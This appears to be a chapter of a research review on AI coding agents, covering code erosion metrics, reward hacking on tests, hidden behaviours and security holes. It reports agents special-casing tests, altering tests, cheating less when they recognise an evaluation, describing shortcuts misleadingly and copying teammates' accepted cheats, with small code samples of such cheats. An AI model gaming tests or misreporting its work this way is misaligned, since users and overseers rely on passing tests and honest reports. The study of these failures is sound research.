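Suppose the rest of the program consisted of 20 functions, each with 16 lines and a complexity of 4. Each would have a mass of 4 × √16 = 16, for a total of 320. Erosion would then rise from 80/400 = 0.20 to 1,425/1,745 = 0.82. Splitting the main function into 12 pieces with a complexity of 8 or 9 each would reduce erosion to zero, even though the program would still contain every decision, because the score measures how complexity is distributed rather than how much there is.

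### Agents compared with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model got through a whole problem without failing a test. The average number of complex functions per program rose from 3.6 at the first checkpoint to 23.7 at the last. For comparison, the researchers applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, using up to 30 commits (saved changes) from the history of each:

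| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Verbosity rose in | 75.5% of runs | 68% of repositories |
| Erosion rose in | 77% of runs | 53% of repositories |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |

The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the human code. The growth rates are harder to compare because they are measured over different steps. An agent's step is one checkpoint, which adds several features to a young program, while a step in a human repository is the change between two sampled commits, which could be a small fix or months of work. Verbosity also rose in most human repositories, so growth alone doesn't distinguish the agents' code.

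Almost all the growth in the agents' verbosity came from duplication, which rose by 96%, while the density of lines that matched a rule rose by only 0.3%. Duplication isn't always a mistake. Transformers, a popular library of AI models, has a verbosity of 0.45 because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

The agents never saw the benchmark's tests, and they kept building on their code whether or not it had passed. The results therefore show that verbosity and erosion accumulate, but not that selection by tests causes this. They are consistent with a model's habits being enough to cause the accumulation, although the models' earlier training on tests may have shaped those habits.

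It's also unclear how much harm erosion does. Its correlation with the share of tests passed at the next checkpoint was −0.018, practically zero. The program's length was a better predictor, correlating at −0.212 with the next pass rate and 0.502 with the next checkpoint's cost. This may be partly because programs are longest at the later checkpoints, where they have the most requirements to meet.

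### Results with newer models

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) ran 35 of the problems with four newer models. Its figures imply that when the models got no feedback on code quality, erosion at the last checkpoint was roughly 0.43 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.63 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 0.71 for GLM-5.3 Flash and 0.83 for GPT-6 Luna. The averages for the 15 earlier models ranged from 0.49 to 0.76, but they cover whole runs, not just the last checkpoint. The newer models therefore don't look clearly better or worse, though none of the four is its developer's strongest.

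In another version of the experiment, the agents received a list of overly complex functions after each change. Erosion fell almost to zero, and the share of hidden tests passed didn't change detectably. Selection by those tests would therefore have favored the tidier programs little, if at all.

A third version listed the changed lines that the agents' own tests did not run. This raised erosion by 0.06 to 0.11 for three of the models, compared with a general reminder about code quality. Of the results in these experiments, this comes closest to showing that pressure from tests harms a program's structure. The agents may have put effort into tests that they would otherwise have put into tidying. But the average rise was only about 0.01 when agents rebuilt existing Python libraries, and asking for more tests is different from discarding code that fails them.

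### Duplicates and unneeded functions in real projects

Benchmarks leave out the people who might clean up an agent's code. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source project, for functions that do the same job as existing ones but are written differently. Ordinary duplicate detectors miss these. The researchers used a neural network to turn each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar purposes got similar lists. They then scored each pull request by the closest match between any of its new functions and any existing one.

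The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people. This suggests that agents more often rewrite something the project already has, but the comparison doesn't adjust for the number of functions in each pull request. A pull request that adds ten functions has ten chances of a close match, so if agents add more functions at a time, their scores would be higher even if each function were no more redundant than a person's.

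Huang and colleagues also classified the emotions in reviewers' comments on a wider set of Python projects. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while those on people's pull requests more often expressed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. The researchers conclude that reviewers overlook the redundancy because the code looks plausible. This may be so, but they measured redundancy in only one project and didn't check whether reviewers were milder about redundant code in particular. Reviewers may also have less reason to get angry at a machine. Duma and colleagues found that some comments on agents' pull requests are instructions to an AI tool, which are likely to sound neutral.

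Code removed during review is a more direct sign of unneeded code. Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *What to Cut?*, followed 12,343 functions that agents added in 1,664 merged pull requests. Reviewers or authors deleted only 2.6% of the functions before merging, but 75.6% of the pull requests were merged without revision. In those that were revised, 9.9% of the functions were removed, some because their whole file was.

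The unrevised pull requests contained about 9,100 functions. If the same share of those was unnecessary as in the revised ones, about 900 unneeded functions entered the projects. The true number is probably lower, because people are more likely to revise a pull request that has problems. Watanabe and colleagues also point out that a function may disappear because the requirements changed or someone merged it with another. They have no figure for human pull requests, so they can't show that agents write more unneeded functions than people do.

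Unneeded functions are hard to recognize from their text alone, because whether a project needs a function depends on the rest of the project. In one example, GPT-4o predicted that a short function that prepared data about computing resources would stay, citing its clear names and careful handling of data, but a reviewer had deleted it. A statistical model that used features such as length and complexity found 82.5% of the deleted functions, but only about one in 20 of the functions it flagged had been deleted.

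### Warnings that stay in the code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after merging, using 302,579 commits by five AI coding tools in 6,299 GitHub repositories. Before and after each commit, they checked the code with programs that look for faults without running it, and recorded which warnings appeared or disappeared. Then they checked whether the new warnings remained in the latest version of the repository.

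About 9% of the commits introduced at least one warning, and together they introduced 484,366. Of these, 89.3% concerned code that is hard to maintain, 6.0% likely errors, and 4.7% security. The most common warning was about code that catches every kind of error, often without reporting it. This resembles the needless precautions that Luo and colleagues measured in coding agents.

Of the warnings the researchers could track, 22.7% remained in the latest versions. The share differed little by age, at 21.3% for warnings less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. One explanation is that people fix a warning soon or not at all. In one project, a maintainer removed a faulty error handler within hours, while in another, an undefined variable that crashed a feature stayed for 42 days.

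But the commits also removed 439,817 maintainability warnings, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. These warnings, which concern style and structure, far outnumbered the security warnings, but security warnings increased, with about 1.5 introduced for every one removed. Likely errors also increased, and about 1,650 commits accounted for all 28,931 of them.

Liu and colleagues did not compare these figures with a human baseline because developers can use AI without leaving a trace, which makes purely human commits hard to identify. A manual check found that about 14% of the warnings were false alarms. The number of surviving warnings passed 100,000 in February 2026, but the number of AI commits was also rising steeply, so the total would have grown even if each commit had left no more warnings than before.

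### A law about size

The same problem affects a more ambitious claim. In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) propose a "Volume-Quality Inverse Law", which says that code gets worse as agents write more of it. They used MetaGPT, in which several agents play the roles of a software team, to build four versions of each of five applications, with more requirements in each version. All 20 programs came from the same language model. A checking tool then counted design problems, which programmers call "smells". The length of a program in lines and its number of architectural smells, such as unstable dependencies between parts, had a rank correlation of 0.94.

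This correlation shows little more than program size. If every program had one smell per 100 lines, longer programs would always have more smells and the rank correlation would be 1, even though all the programs were equally good. Evidence for the law would have to show that the number of smells per line rises with length, but Zhu and colleagues correlated raw counts. Their correlations for smaller-scale smells were also weaker, at 0.53 and 0.59, and versions with more requirements didn't have detectably more smells. With only five programs at each level, though, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect.

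### Programs that slow down as they run

Problems can also build up in a running program even if its code doesn't change. A program may keep data it no longer needs, or leave temporary files behind, until the computer runs short of memory or disk space. Engineers call this software aging. A test that takes a few seconds is unlikely to reveal it.

Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026), in *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, looked for aging in AI-written programs. They asked language models to write four small web services in each of three programming languages. If a program failed its functional tests, they discarded it and had the model write a new one, without correcting anything by hand. They then sent the 12 programs that passed a constant stream of requests for 48 hours.

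Memory use rose in 11 of the 12, by between 1.3 and 4.4 megabytes per hour. At the fastest rate, a program would use up the test machine's 16 gigabytes of memory in about five months. In seven cases, the program also responded more slowly and handled fewer requests, though some of these changes were tiny.

The code contained plausible causes. One program added each new credit card record to an in-memory table with no size limit. An image converter could leave uploaded files on the disk when a conversion failed. A functional test can confirm that the user gets an error message then and still miss the leftover file.

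Santos and colleagues also ran three human-written Python programs that did similar jobs. Their memory use grew faster than that of the AI-written ones in every case:

| Program | AI-written, MB per hour | Human-written, MB per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Image converter | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| Process monitor | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Availability checker | 2.8 | 5.0 |

Three loosely matched pairs can't show that AI-written programs age more slowly, but they give no reason to think such programs age faster. The researchers measured memory use across the whole machine, including the operating system, so growth doesn't prove that the programs themselves leaked memory. The experiment does show that programs with missing cleanup code and tables that can grow without limit can pass functional tests, and human-written programs with the same faults presumably could too.

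### Other explanations

Haste may cause some of the decay in real projects, but it can't be the whole explanation. Developers who use agents produce more code and have less time to tidy each piece. In SlopCodeBench, though, the agents' code got worse even with no hurried people involved and no cap on steps or cost.

Much of the gap in average code quality between agents and people may come from what the agents were told to do. The standard prompt in SlopCodeBench told agents to satisfy the requirements and added, "That is all you need to do." When the prompt asked for clean code instead, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average of 0.34. Quality still declined from checkpoint to checkpoint in most cases, so the decline seems to have other causes.

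Training data is harder to assess. Models learn from human code, much of which is short scripts and exercises that may be less well organized than the 473 repositories. Differences between models suggest that other parts of training matter too. Average erosion rose from 0.70 to 0.76 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, but fell from 0.73 to 0.49 between GPT 5.2 Codex and GPT 5.5. Both developers can draw on much the same public code, so the difference probably comes from later training or from the software that runs the agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) provides similar evidence from 26,283 merged pull requests over 90 days, in which agents differed more from one another than from people on several measures of quality and maintenance.

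The starting code also matters. In SlopCodeBench every program starts from nothing, so the agents can't have inherited the problems in their code. When Chapados and colleagues had agents update published projects to their next release, average erosion started at 0.33 and, without feedback, rose by about 0.001 at most. Most of the code was still the original, so even badly organized additions would have barely changed the average. In a large project, the effect of an agent's habits may take many releases to show in the overall figures.

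Projects that adopt agents may also have been getting more complex anyway. To account for this, He, Miller and colleagues compared changes in 807 repositories that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with changes in other projects. Liu and colleagues summarize the result as a temporary gain in speed and a lasting increase in complexity. Comparing changes gives better evidence of an effect than simply comparing AI code with human code, but it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from the tool and how much from the people using it. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) describes a plan for a closer comparison, in which researchers will return projects to their state just before a person fixed a problem, have agents fix the same problem, and compare the two solutions.

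## How AI-written code passes tests without doing the job

Code can pass every test and still not do what its users need, which is a separate problem from being bloated or badly organized. A coding agent can produce such code by making a mistake that the tests miss, by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers ("special-casing"), or by changing the tests themselves ("test tampering"). Researchers usually call special-casing and test tampering "reward hacking", meaning earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

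### Mistakes, special cases and altered tests

The task of returning the largest of three numbers can illustrate all of these. Three of its four tests expect 7, and the one with the input 5, 5, 1 expects 5. This version contains an honest error:

```
def largest(a, b, c):
    m = 0
    if a > m: m = a
    if b > m: m = b
    if c > m: m = c
    return m
```

Its author wanted the largest number but forgot that all three could be negative. The next version special-cases the tests:

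```
def largest(a, b, c):
    if (a, b, c) == (5, 5, 1): return 5
    return 7
```

The special-casing version also passes all four tests, although it never checks which number is larger. Apart from the one input it recognizes, it is right only when the largest number is 7. The honest version is right for seven inputs out of eight if positive and negative numbers are equally likely.

Tampering starts with a test that fails. Suppose someone adds a fifth test with three negative numbers, and the honest version fails it. The agent could fix the program, or it could change the test:

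```
before:  assert largest(-3, -1, -2) == -1
after:   assert largest(-3, -1, -2) == 0
```

Deleting the test or switching it off would work too. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which catalogs the shortcuts of coding agents, counts any change to whatever decides correctness as tampering, including changes to stored files of expected output. In one of its examples, an agent acknowledged a restriction on modifying tests, then added a test file of its own. That may have broken a rule, but a new file doesn't make the existing tests easier to pass. Counts of tampering therefore depend on how researchers define it.

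A mistake, a special case and an altered test can all lead to a full list of passes, so the code is equally likely to be kept in each case, whatever the agent was trying to do. Tampering also has a lasting effect on selection, because the altered test stays in the suite and applies to every later change. In the original example, the proper fifth test would remove the six wrong programs that pass the other four tests, while the altered one removes the six correct programs.

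Programmers have always made mistakes that tests miss. Special-casing and tampering are much less familiar in human work, at least on this scale. Someone who needs a working program gains nothing from a function that nearly always returns 7, and colleagues who read the code would notice it. People do sometimes switch off a failing test before a deadline, but they usually know they did it and can explain why. But when developers train a model on test results, most of the programs it writes have no use beyond their score. The closest precedent is automatic program repair, where GenProg once deleted the file of correct answers.

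### Honest errors and the tests that miss them

The agents in SlopCodeBench never saw the benchmark's tests, so they could neither special-case nor alter them. Their failures suggest how many wrong programs a narrow test suite lets through without any cheating. Orlanski and colleagues gave the label "core" to tests that cover what the requirements state or show outright. GPT 5.5 passed the core tests at 131 of the 196 checkpoints, but passed all the tests of the new features at only 55. A team that had only the core tests would have accepted 131 programs, of which 76 (58%) were faulty. Some of those faults are debatable, because the agents had to infer unusual cases that the requirements don't spell out.

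Developers of real projects wrote the tests in SWE-bench, and these tests miss errors too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) cites two efforts to evaluate patches for this benchmark more rigorously, UTBoost and SWE-ABS. SWE-ABS strengthened the benchmark and found that success rates had been inflated. This agrees with Ahmed and colleagues' finding that some patches pass the tests for the reported bug but break behavior that a project's older tests check.

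A stronger test can expose a wrong program without showing how it came to be wrong. In *SpecBench* (2026), agents received a description of a large program and visible tests that each tried one feature on its own. Held-out tests combined the same features, as a real user would. Every leading agent passed practically all the visible tests, but gaps remained on the held-out ones, and smaller models had larger gaps. *SpecBench* treats the whole gap as a measure of reward hacking. That seems too broad, because honest mistakes also commonly produce features that work separately but fail together.

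### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolates shortcuts by using tasks that an honest agent is certain to fail. The tasks are adapted from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. One version changes the expected result of a single test so that it contradicts the task description. The other adds a second copy of a test with a different expected result, so that the two tests contradict each other. Agents are instructed to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if they find a flawed one. A pass therefore reveals a shortcut, and the ideal score is 0%.

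Agents could read and edit the test files and had up to ten attempts. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered test and 54% of those with contradictory tests, where the average for all eight models was 38%. On LiveCodeBench tasks with one altered test, it passed only 2.9%. The 54% is better evidence of cheating than the 76%, because an agent might mistake a single altered test for a more exact statement of what the developers want, whereas no sensible program can satisfy two contradictory tests.

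Some agents rewrote the tests, and others wrote code that handled the test cases specially. Two subtler methods were replacing the comparison with one that always reports a match, and counting calls so that the same input could give a different answer the second time. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of their cheats on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14% of the time. Write-protecting the test files therefore stopped most of the cheating by Claude Opus 4.1 but did less against models with more varied methods.

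Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on small tasks. On LiveCodeBench with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in over 85% of cases under the two loosest prompts and in 1% under the strictest. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt lowered its cheating rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents end the task by flagging it for a person worked better there. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

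By contrast, when models received feedback and could submit several times, their average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on the contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%. By the survivor formula, honest mistakes already accumulate among programs that pass only after several attempts, and retrying adds shortcuts as well.

Cheating is the only way to pass any task in ImpossibleBench, so these rates don't mean that GPT-5 cheated on half of its ordinary work. The closest situations in a real project are a faulty test and a task too hard for the agent.

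### Do newer models cheat less?

Anthropic reports that its models sometimes cheat on coding tasks. *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the system card (safety report) that the company published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, gives cheating rates on Anthropic's own set of impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45% and 37.5%, respectively. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, states that the model cheats successfully in training environments "at or near the lowest rates of any recent model". But when answers had leaked into its coding environment, it used them without telling the user about as often as most earlier models did, though less often than Claude Opus 5.

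Results from outside tests are less consistent. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for deliberate exploitation among passing results on five benchmark suites for agents. Among models released before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, violations generally became more common with each release. The comparison used only tasks that every model compared had passed, so newer models didn't score worse because they passed more tasks. However, it didn't adjust for whether agents could reach the internet or a project's history, where the real solution may be available, so some of the increase may come from better opportunities to cheat.

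Agents generally cheat much more when a task gives them the opportunity. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found that an automatic check flagged most runs on one task for cheating, while no agent cheated on a set of competition mathematics problems. The rate also varied by model, with GLM-5.2 averaging 1.6 instances per run and two GPT models averaging 0.3 and 0.1. Most of these cases involved training another model on examples written to cover the test questions it had failed. This is also special-casing, but in a trained model rather than a program's source code.

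The newest figures come from a forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, which peralice (2026) calls very tentative. The post tested models in environments that tempt them to take a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5, in about 30%. In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

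If a model cheats less when it recognizes a test, its developer's tests will understate how much it cheats elsewhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness of a test seemed to have shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioral audit of Mythos 5.2, and in 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

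The decline is probably real for simple, recognizable shortcuts, since Anthropic and peralice both observed it, but it may not extend to subtler ones. peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary task with a flawed grader and a target that was hard to reach honestly. The model moved work outside the part of the program that the grader timed and tailored its code to the evaluation data. Anthropic noted on August 31 that reducing reward hacking during training becomes harder as models advance.

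### What a shortcut leaves in the code

Cheating rates describe a model's behavior, but someone who inherits the software needs to know what the agent left in it. Code that an agent copies from the real fix in a project's history may be correct, even though copying it is cheating on a benchmark. But a special case written to pass a test, or an altered test, stays in the project until someone finds it.

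The most extreme example in *SpecBench* is a 2,900-line "compiler" that is really a table of memorized test inputs, so it can't translate anything its author hadn't seen in the tests. Each entry presumably serves some test, which would fail if the entry were deleted. The table therefore isn't ineffective code by the definition used for evolved programs, and a tool that removes code the tests don't depend on would keep it.

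Because impossible tests are rare in practice, honest errors probably account for more of the wrong code than shortcuts do. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent makes 1,000 changes and can't pass the tests honestly for 50 of them. If it cheats in 30% of those cases, it leaves 15 shortcuts. If one in ten of the other 950 changes contains a mistake that the tests miss, it also leaves 95 honest errors. A project with very demanding or faulty tests would have a higher share of shortcuts. Code that special-cases the tests, however, tends to be wrong for nearly every other input, whereas an honest error may affect only a few.

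A model's description of its code change may not reveal a shortcut. The numbers in Fable 5.2's explanations differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference materially changed what the code did. The explanations made the solutions look honest, so peralice at first thought the grader had wrongly flagged the model for cheating. A reviewer who reads the description and skims the code could easily make the same mistake.

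Automatic reviewers miss many cases as well. Zhong and colleagues had language models look for cheating in attempts that had passed impossible tests. The models detected 86% to 89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

### How one accepted cheat leads to others

In genetic programming, later programs inherit a survivor's code. Agents can also read a survivor's code and imitate it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a problem from ImpossibleBench with one faulty test. The instructions forbade special-casing and changing tests, and told the agent to write "ABORT" and explain if it couldn't complete the task. Agents in teams could also open a file of their teammates' code, usually labeled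 as accepted or rejected by the visible tests.

Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Both team figures come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, which about 80% of the agents used. The table shows its results in several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
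| The task alone | 7% |
| A sentence explaining that code gets accepted if it passes the visible tests | 44% |
| One accepted cheat by a teammate | 96% |
| Three accepted cheats by teammates | 100% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Imitation explains only part of the rise from 7% to 94%, because one sentence about how selection works was enough to raise the rate to 44% before any teammate had cheated. A working cheat also shows the agent how to cheat, which helps explain why many agents copied cheats that the reviewer had rejected. But agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record showed it as accepted.

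Models differed widely. When they could see one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. In peralice's environments, the same model cheated in about 30% of runs. The clear prohibition and the option to abort may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed in other ways. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so these results don't show that one developer's models generally cheat less than another's.

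Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbors' unlabeled code. One agent in each network cheated by design. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In a separate experiment with small teams, warnings helped if they came early. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat was unlabeled, compared with 82% if the record had already marked it as accepted.

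The habit mostly disappeared when agents could no longer see the earlier cheat. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. An agent that starts each session with no memory of the last should therefore pick up cheating mainly from code it can still read.

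A shared repository keeps accepted code in view, as Vaid's record does, but an agent working in a repository more often sees code written for other tasks. The agents in the experiments saw other solutions to the same problem they were working on, with the same faulty test. The weak carryover to new problems suggests that an old special case would spread less in a repository, except where later work has to pass the same test.

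## Behaviour that no test exercises

Users will probably notice a function that special-cases its tests. Other faults need an unusual input or a particular condition and can stay out of sight for years. The table gives five sources of hidden behaviour (what a program does where its tests never look), with examples from an imaginary online shop that passes all its tests:

| Source | Example | Why the tests pass |
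|---|---|---|
| Untested error path | When a bank declines a card, the shop ships the order anyway | Every test card works |
| Silent fallback | When the exchange-rate service is down, the shop uses a rate of 1 | The service is always up during tests |
| Leftover feature | An old discount page still works, although no link leads to it | The tests visit only the new page |
| Security hole | Changing the order number in the web address shows another customer's order | Each test customer looks only at their own orders |
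| Planted function | A secret code makes any order free | No test enters the code |

One more test would expose any of these behaviours, if someone thought of writing it. Until then, the shop survives as if the behaviour weren't there. Selection by tests mostly tolerates hidden behaviour, but it can also encourage fallbacks and protect leftover features, and tests sometimes catch a planted function through its side effects.

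### The chance of missing a rare behaviour

Suppose that a behaviour occurs for a share *p* of the inputs that people use, and that *N* tests draw their inputs at random from the same mix. Each test misses the behaviour with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them miss it is:

```
(1 − p)^N
```

If an input has a one-in-a-million chance (*p*) of triggering a behaviour and there are 10,000 tests (*N*), the chance that none of them triggers it is 99%. A 95% chance of finding it would take about three million tests. But a shop with a million orders a day would run into it about once a day.

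If all *N* tests pass, the formula also gives a 95% upper bound on *p*, the value at which all *N* would pass only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> = 0.05 puts this bound at about 3/*N*. After 10,000 passing tests, the behaviour could still affect 3 in 10,000 inputs, or 300 orders a day.

All this assumes that the inputs are random and that a test detects the behaviour when it occurs. Programmers usually choose their inputs, which helps with problems they foresee. If banks rarely decline cards, one test with a declined card is more useful than thousands of random orders. For problems that nobody foresaw, chosen inputs may be worse than random ones, because a programmer or agent that forgot a case when writing the program will probably forget it again when writing the tests.

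The length of the program doesn't appear in the formula, so a longer program doesn't make any single behaviour harder to find by random testing. But it can contain more such behaviours. If it has 1,000 of them, each with a separate one-in-a-million trigger, 10,000 random tests will miss about 990. A longer program also takes more work to search by reading.

### Triggers that someone chooses

A planted function is worse than a rare accident because its author picks the trigger. Suppose the shop's secret code is eight random lowercase letters. There are about 209 billion such codes, so a million random guesses would have about a 1 in 209,000 chance of including the right one.

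Neither ordinary tests nor ordinary customers' inputs include guesses at codes. In the mix of inputs that customers produce, *p* is practically zero, so no number of clean tests drawn from that mix is evidence that the function is absent. The bound of 3/*N* still holds, but it limits only how often customers trigger the function by chance, and the function's author can trigger it at will. The trigger could also be a date or the name of a particular computer, in which case even a test with the right input would miss the function unless it also recreated that condition.

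Accidental security holes are similar in some ways. The programmer didn't choose the trigger, but an attacker can search for it and then use it repeatedly. A hole that one customer in a million would trigger by chance can therefore do far more harm than an equally rare ordinary fault.

### Error handling that never runs

Tests often don't run the code that handles errors. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests by five coding agents in open-source projects. Of the 4,387 requests that changed program code, half changed no tests. The researchers also ran the test suites for the merged requests whose projects they could build. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the agents' new lines in Java and 27.0% in Python.

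When agents changed tests as well as code, the share of new lines that the tests ran went up in 36% of the Java requests and 23% of the Python ones. Many of the Java requests had no room for improvement, because existing tests already ran every new line. In Python, about three-quarters of the requests without a gain added tests, but those tests ran other code.

Error-handling code was the least tested. In Python, tests missed 81% of the 1,356 new lines inside error-handling blocks, compared with 63% of assignments. The Java figure was 86%, but it is based on only 43 lines. Dipongkor and colleagues did not compare agents' pull requests with human ones, so agents may be no worse than people in this respect. The figures also understate how much code goes unchecked, since a line counts as covered if it runs, even when no test checks the result.

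Selection by tests has no influence on the contents of an error handler that never runs during the tests. But if training on tests causes models to add needless precautions, it produces more of the code that test suites are worst at checking.

### Fallbacks that hide failures

Some error handling makes a failure look like a success:

```
def save_order(order):
    try:
        database.save(order)
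    except Exception:
        log("could not save order")
    return "ok"
```

If the database is down, the customer sees "ok" but the order is lost, and the only trace is a line in a log. In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) gives a similar example and suggests that training teaches models to write such code. People who rate programs mark them down much more for crashing than for returning a poor result.

Tests can have the same effect. A test might open the shop's price page on a computer without a network connection and check only that the page loads. A version that stops with an error when it can't get the exchange rate would fail, while one that assumes a rate of 1 would pass, so the test selects for the fallback. A test that disconnects the database and requires an error message would reject the function above. Selection can therefore create silent fallbacks or remove them, depending on whether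 anyone has decided what should happen in a failure and written a test for it.

To test whether AI-written code has more of these patterns, Parris built a scanner and ran it on 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people. It reported 0.435 serious findings per file in the AI code and 0.242 in the human code, a ratio of 1.8. An earlier comparison of 600 files found a ratio of 1.3. These results come from one person testing a hypothesis with a tool designed around it, and some fallbacks are harmless, such as showing a default picture when a photo won't load. The results are consistent with the catch-all error handlers that Liu and colleagues often found in AI commits.

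### Features that tests keep alive

Leftover features often exist because models tend to work around old code instead of deleting it. Code written this way could still pass the tests in Ebrahimi and colleagues' study.

But a test suite can also make a leftover feature hard to remove. Suppose the shop's developers added a switch that skips the password check so that tests could log in quickly. If 300 tests use the switch, removing it makes all 300 fail, but no test fails if someone leaves it on in the live shop. An agent that judges its work by the test results therefore has a strong reason to keep the switch. Parris's scanner looks for features like this, with one check for settings that disable safeguards and another for rules that the code relaxes during development.

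People sometimes find leftovers while changing the code for another reason, but this may happen less often with agents' code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites Rahman and Shihab's finding that agent-written code is modified less often than human code. When people do modify it, they are more often correcting it than adapting it to new needs.

### Working code with security holes

The best measurements of hidden behaviour concern security. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied "vibe coding", which means describing the software one wants and accepting an agent's code with little review. Its benchmark, SusVibes, uses 186 features from open-source Python projects. Programmers had written each feature with a security hole and later repaired it. The researchers removed the feature and asked agents to write it again from a description that didn't mention the danger.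 One set of tests then checked whether the new code worked, and another checked whether it had the same hole.

The agent that did best on the first set, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks. Its code was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so 79% of its working solutions were insecure. In one task, for the web framework Django, its function accepted and rejected the right passwords, so it would pass a test that checks only the answers. But in some cases it answered immediately, where the secure version deliberately takes as long as usual, and an attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist.

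Newer agents are much better at writing code that works, but most of the code they write for security-sensitive tasks is still insecure. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six of these agents 450 tasks in seven programming languages, based on 150 real security holes. Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the solutions worked, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5 had the highest share of solutions that were both working and secure, at 25.1%.

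One of their examples shows how little an agent's own testing may help. Kimi K3 had to write a program that imports data from uploaded files. It wrote its own tests, found and fixed a problem with damaged files, and had 33 checks by the end. The finished program passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the standard file reader it used executes certain instructions inside a file. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe version of the same reader.

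These rates don't apply to ordinary code. Both benchmarks consist of features whose original code had a security hole. The results show that passing functional tests is weak evidence of security, even for the strongest models. They can't show that agents are worse than people, because the original code would score zero on the same security tests.

Wu and colleagues found that agents produced working, secure code in 34% of attempts when the danger was a memory error, which a programmer can prevent with a check at that point in the code. The rate was only 0.7% when the danger was revealing data to the wrong people. The shop's flaw with the order numbers resembles the second case, since code that shows an order can be well written and still lack a rule about who may see it. Unless the rule is in the description or a test, the agent has to think of it.

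### Whether tests select for insecure code

Tests let security holes through, and selection by tests would favour insecure code if secure code failed more often. There is some evidence from 2025 that it does. When Zhao and colleagues had the agent list likely security risks before writing, the share of secure solutions rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share of working ones fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. An agent that concentrates on security may neglect the feature's purpose or block inputs it should accept.

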